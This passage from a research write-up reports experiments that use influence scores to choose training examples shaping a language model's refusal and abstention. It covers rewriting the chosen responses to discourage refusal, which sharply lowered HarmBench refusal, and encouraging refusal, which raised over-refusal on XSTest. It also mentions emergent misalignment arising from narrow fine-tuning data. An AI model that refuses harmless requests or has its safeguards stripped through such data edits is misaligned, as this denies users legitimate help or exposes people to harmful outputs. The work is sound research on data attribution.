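| Rewrite to encourage refusal | 0.880 | 0.831 | 0.795 |
| Rewrite to discourage refusal | 0.334 | 0.471 | 0.346 |
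| Double the weight | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.793 |
| Delete | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.763 |

If the influence scores accurately predicted the effects of reweighting, doubling the helpful examples and deleting the harmful ones should each have raised the model's score. Each lowered it slightly, as did the two opposite changes. Since all four results are within 0.013 of the unmodified model, they probably reflect noise more than a reversed effect.

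Rewriting clearly worked, but the choice of examples to rewrite didn't always matter. When the rewritten responses discouraged refusal, random examples were almost as effective as the helpful ones and more effective than the harmful ones. The choice mattered more on another benchmark, HarmBench, where the same change reduced the score from 0.841 to 0.416 with helpful examples and to 0.631 with random ones. A drawback of encouraging refusal was that rewriting the helpful examples lowered the score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, from 0.516 to 0.252.

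Luo and colleagues conclude that influence scores can identify good places to intervene even when reweighting has little effect. Their results on abstention support this, since examples chosen by influence had larger and more lasting effects than those chosen by TRAK and other methods. Many of the selected examples concerned questions without a reliable answer, including cases where the original response should have declined to answer but didn't.

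Influence theory can also explain part of the rewriting effect. Replacing a response means deleting one example and adding another, so to first order the effect depends on the difference between their influence scores. When Luo and colleagues recomputed the scores with the new responses, which declined to answer, the scores rose sharply, and those of the harmful examples changed from negative to positive. The formula therefore predicted the right direction for rewriting, where the change in the gradient was large, but was of little use for predicting the effect of reweighting.

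The experiment can't show whether reweighting failed because of EK-FAC's curvature or because of the formula, and the cause may be neither. Many other examples may teach the same behaviour, so removing 2.5% of the data changes little. The scores also concern the log-probability of chosen responses, while the test counts how often the model declines. Redundancy might also explain why Jaburi and colleagues got a different result. If emergent misalignment comes mainly from a narrow set of fine-tuning examples, deleting them removes most of its source, whereas many parts of a model's training data can teach it to refuse or abstain.
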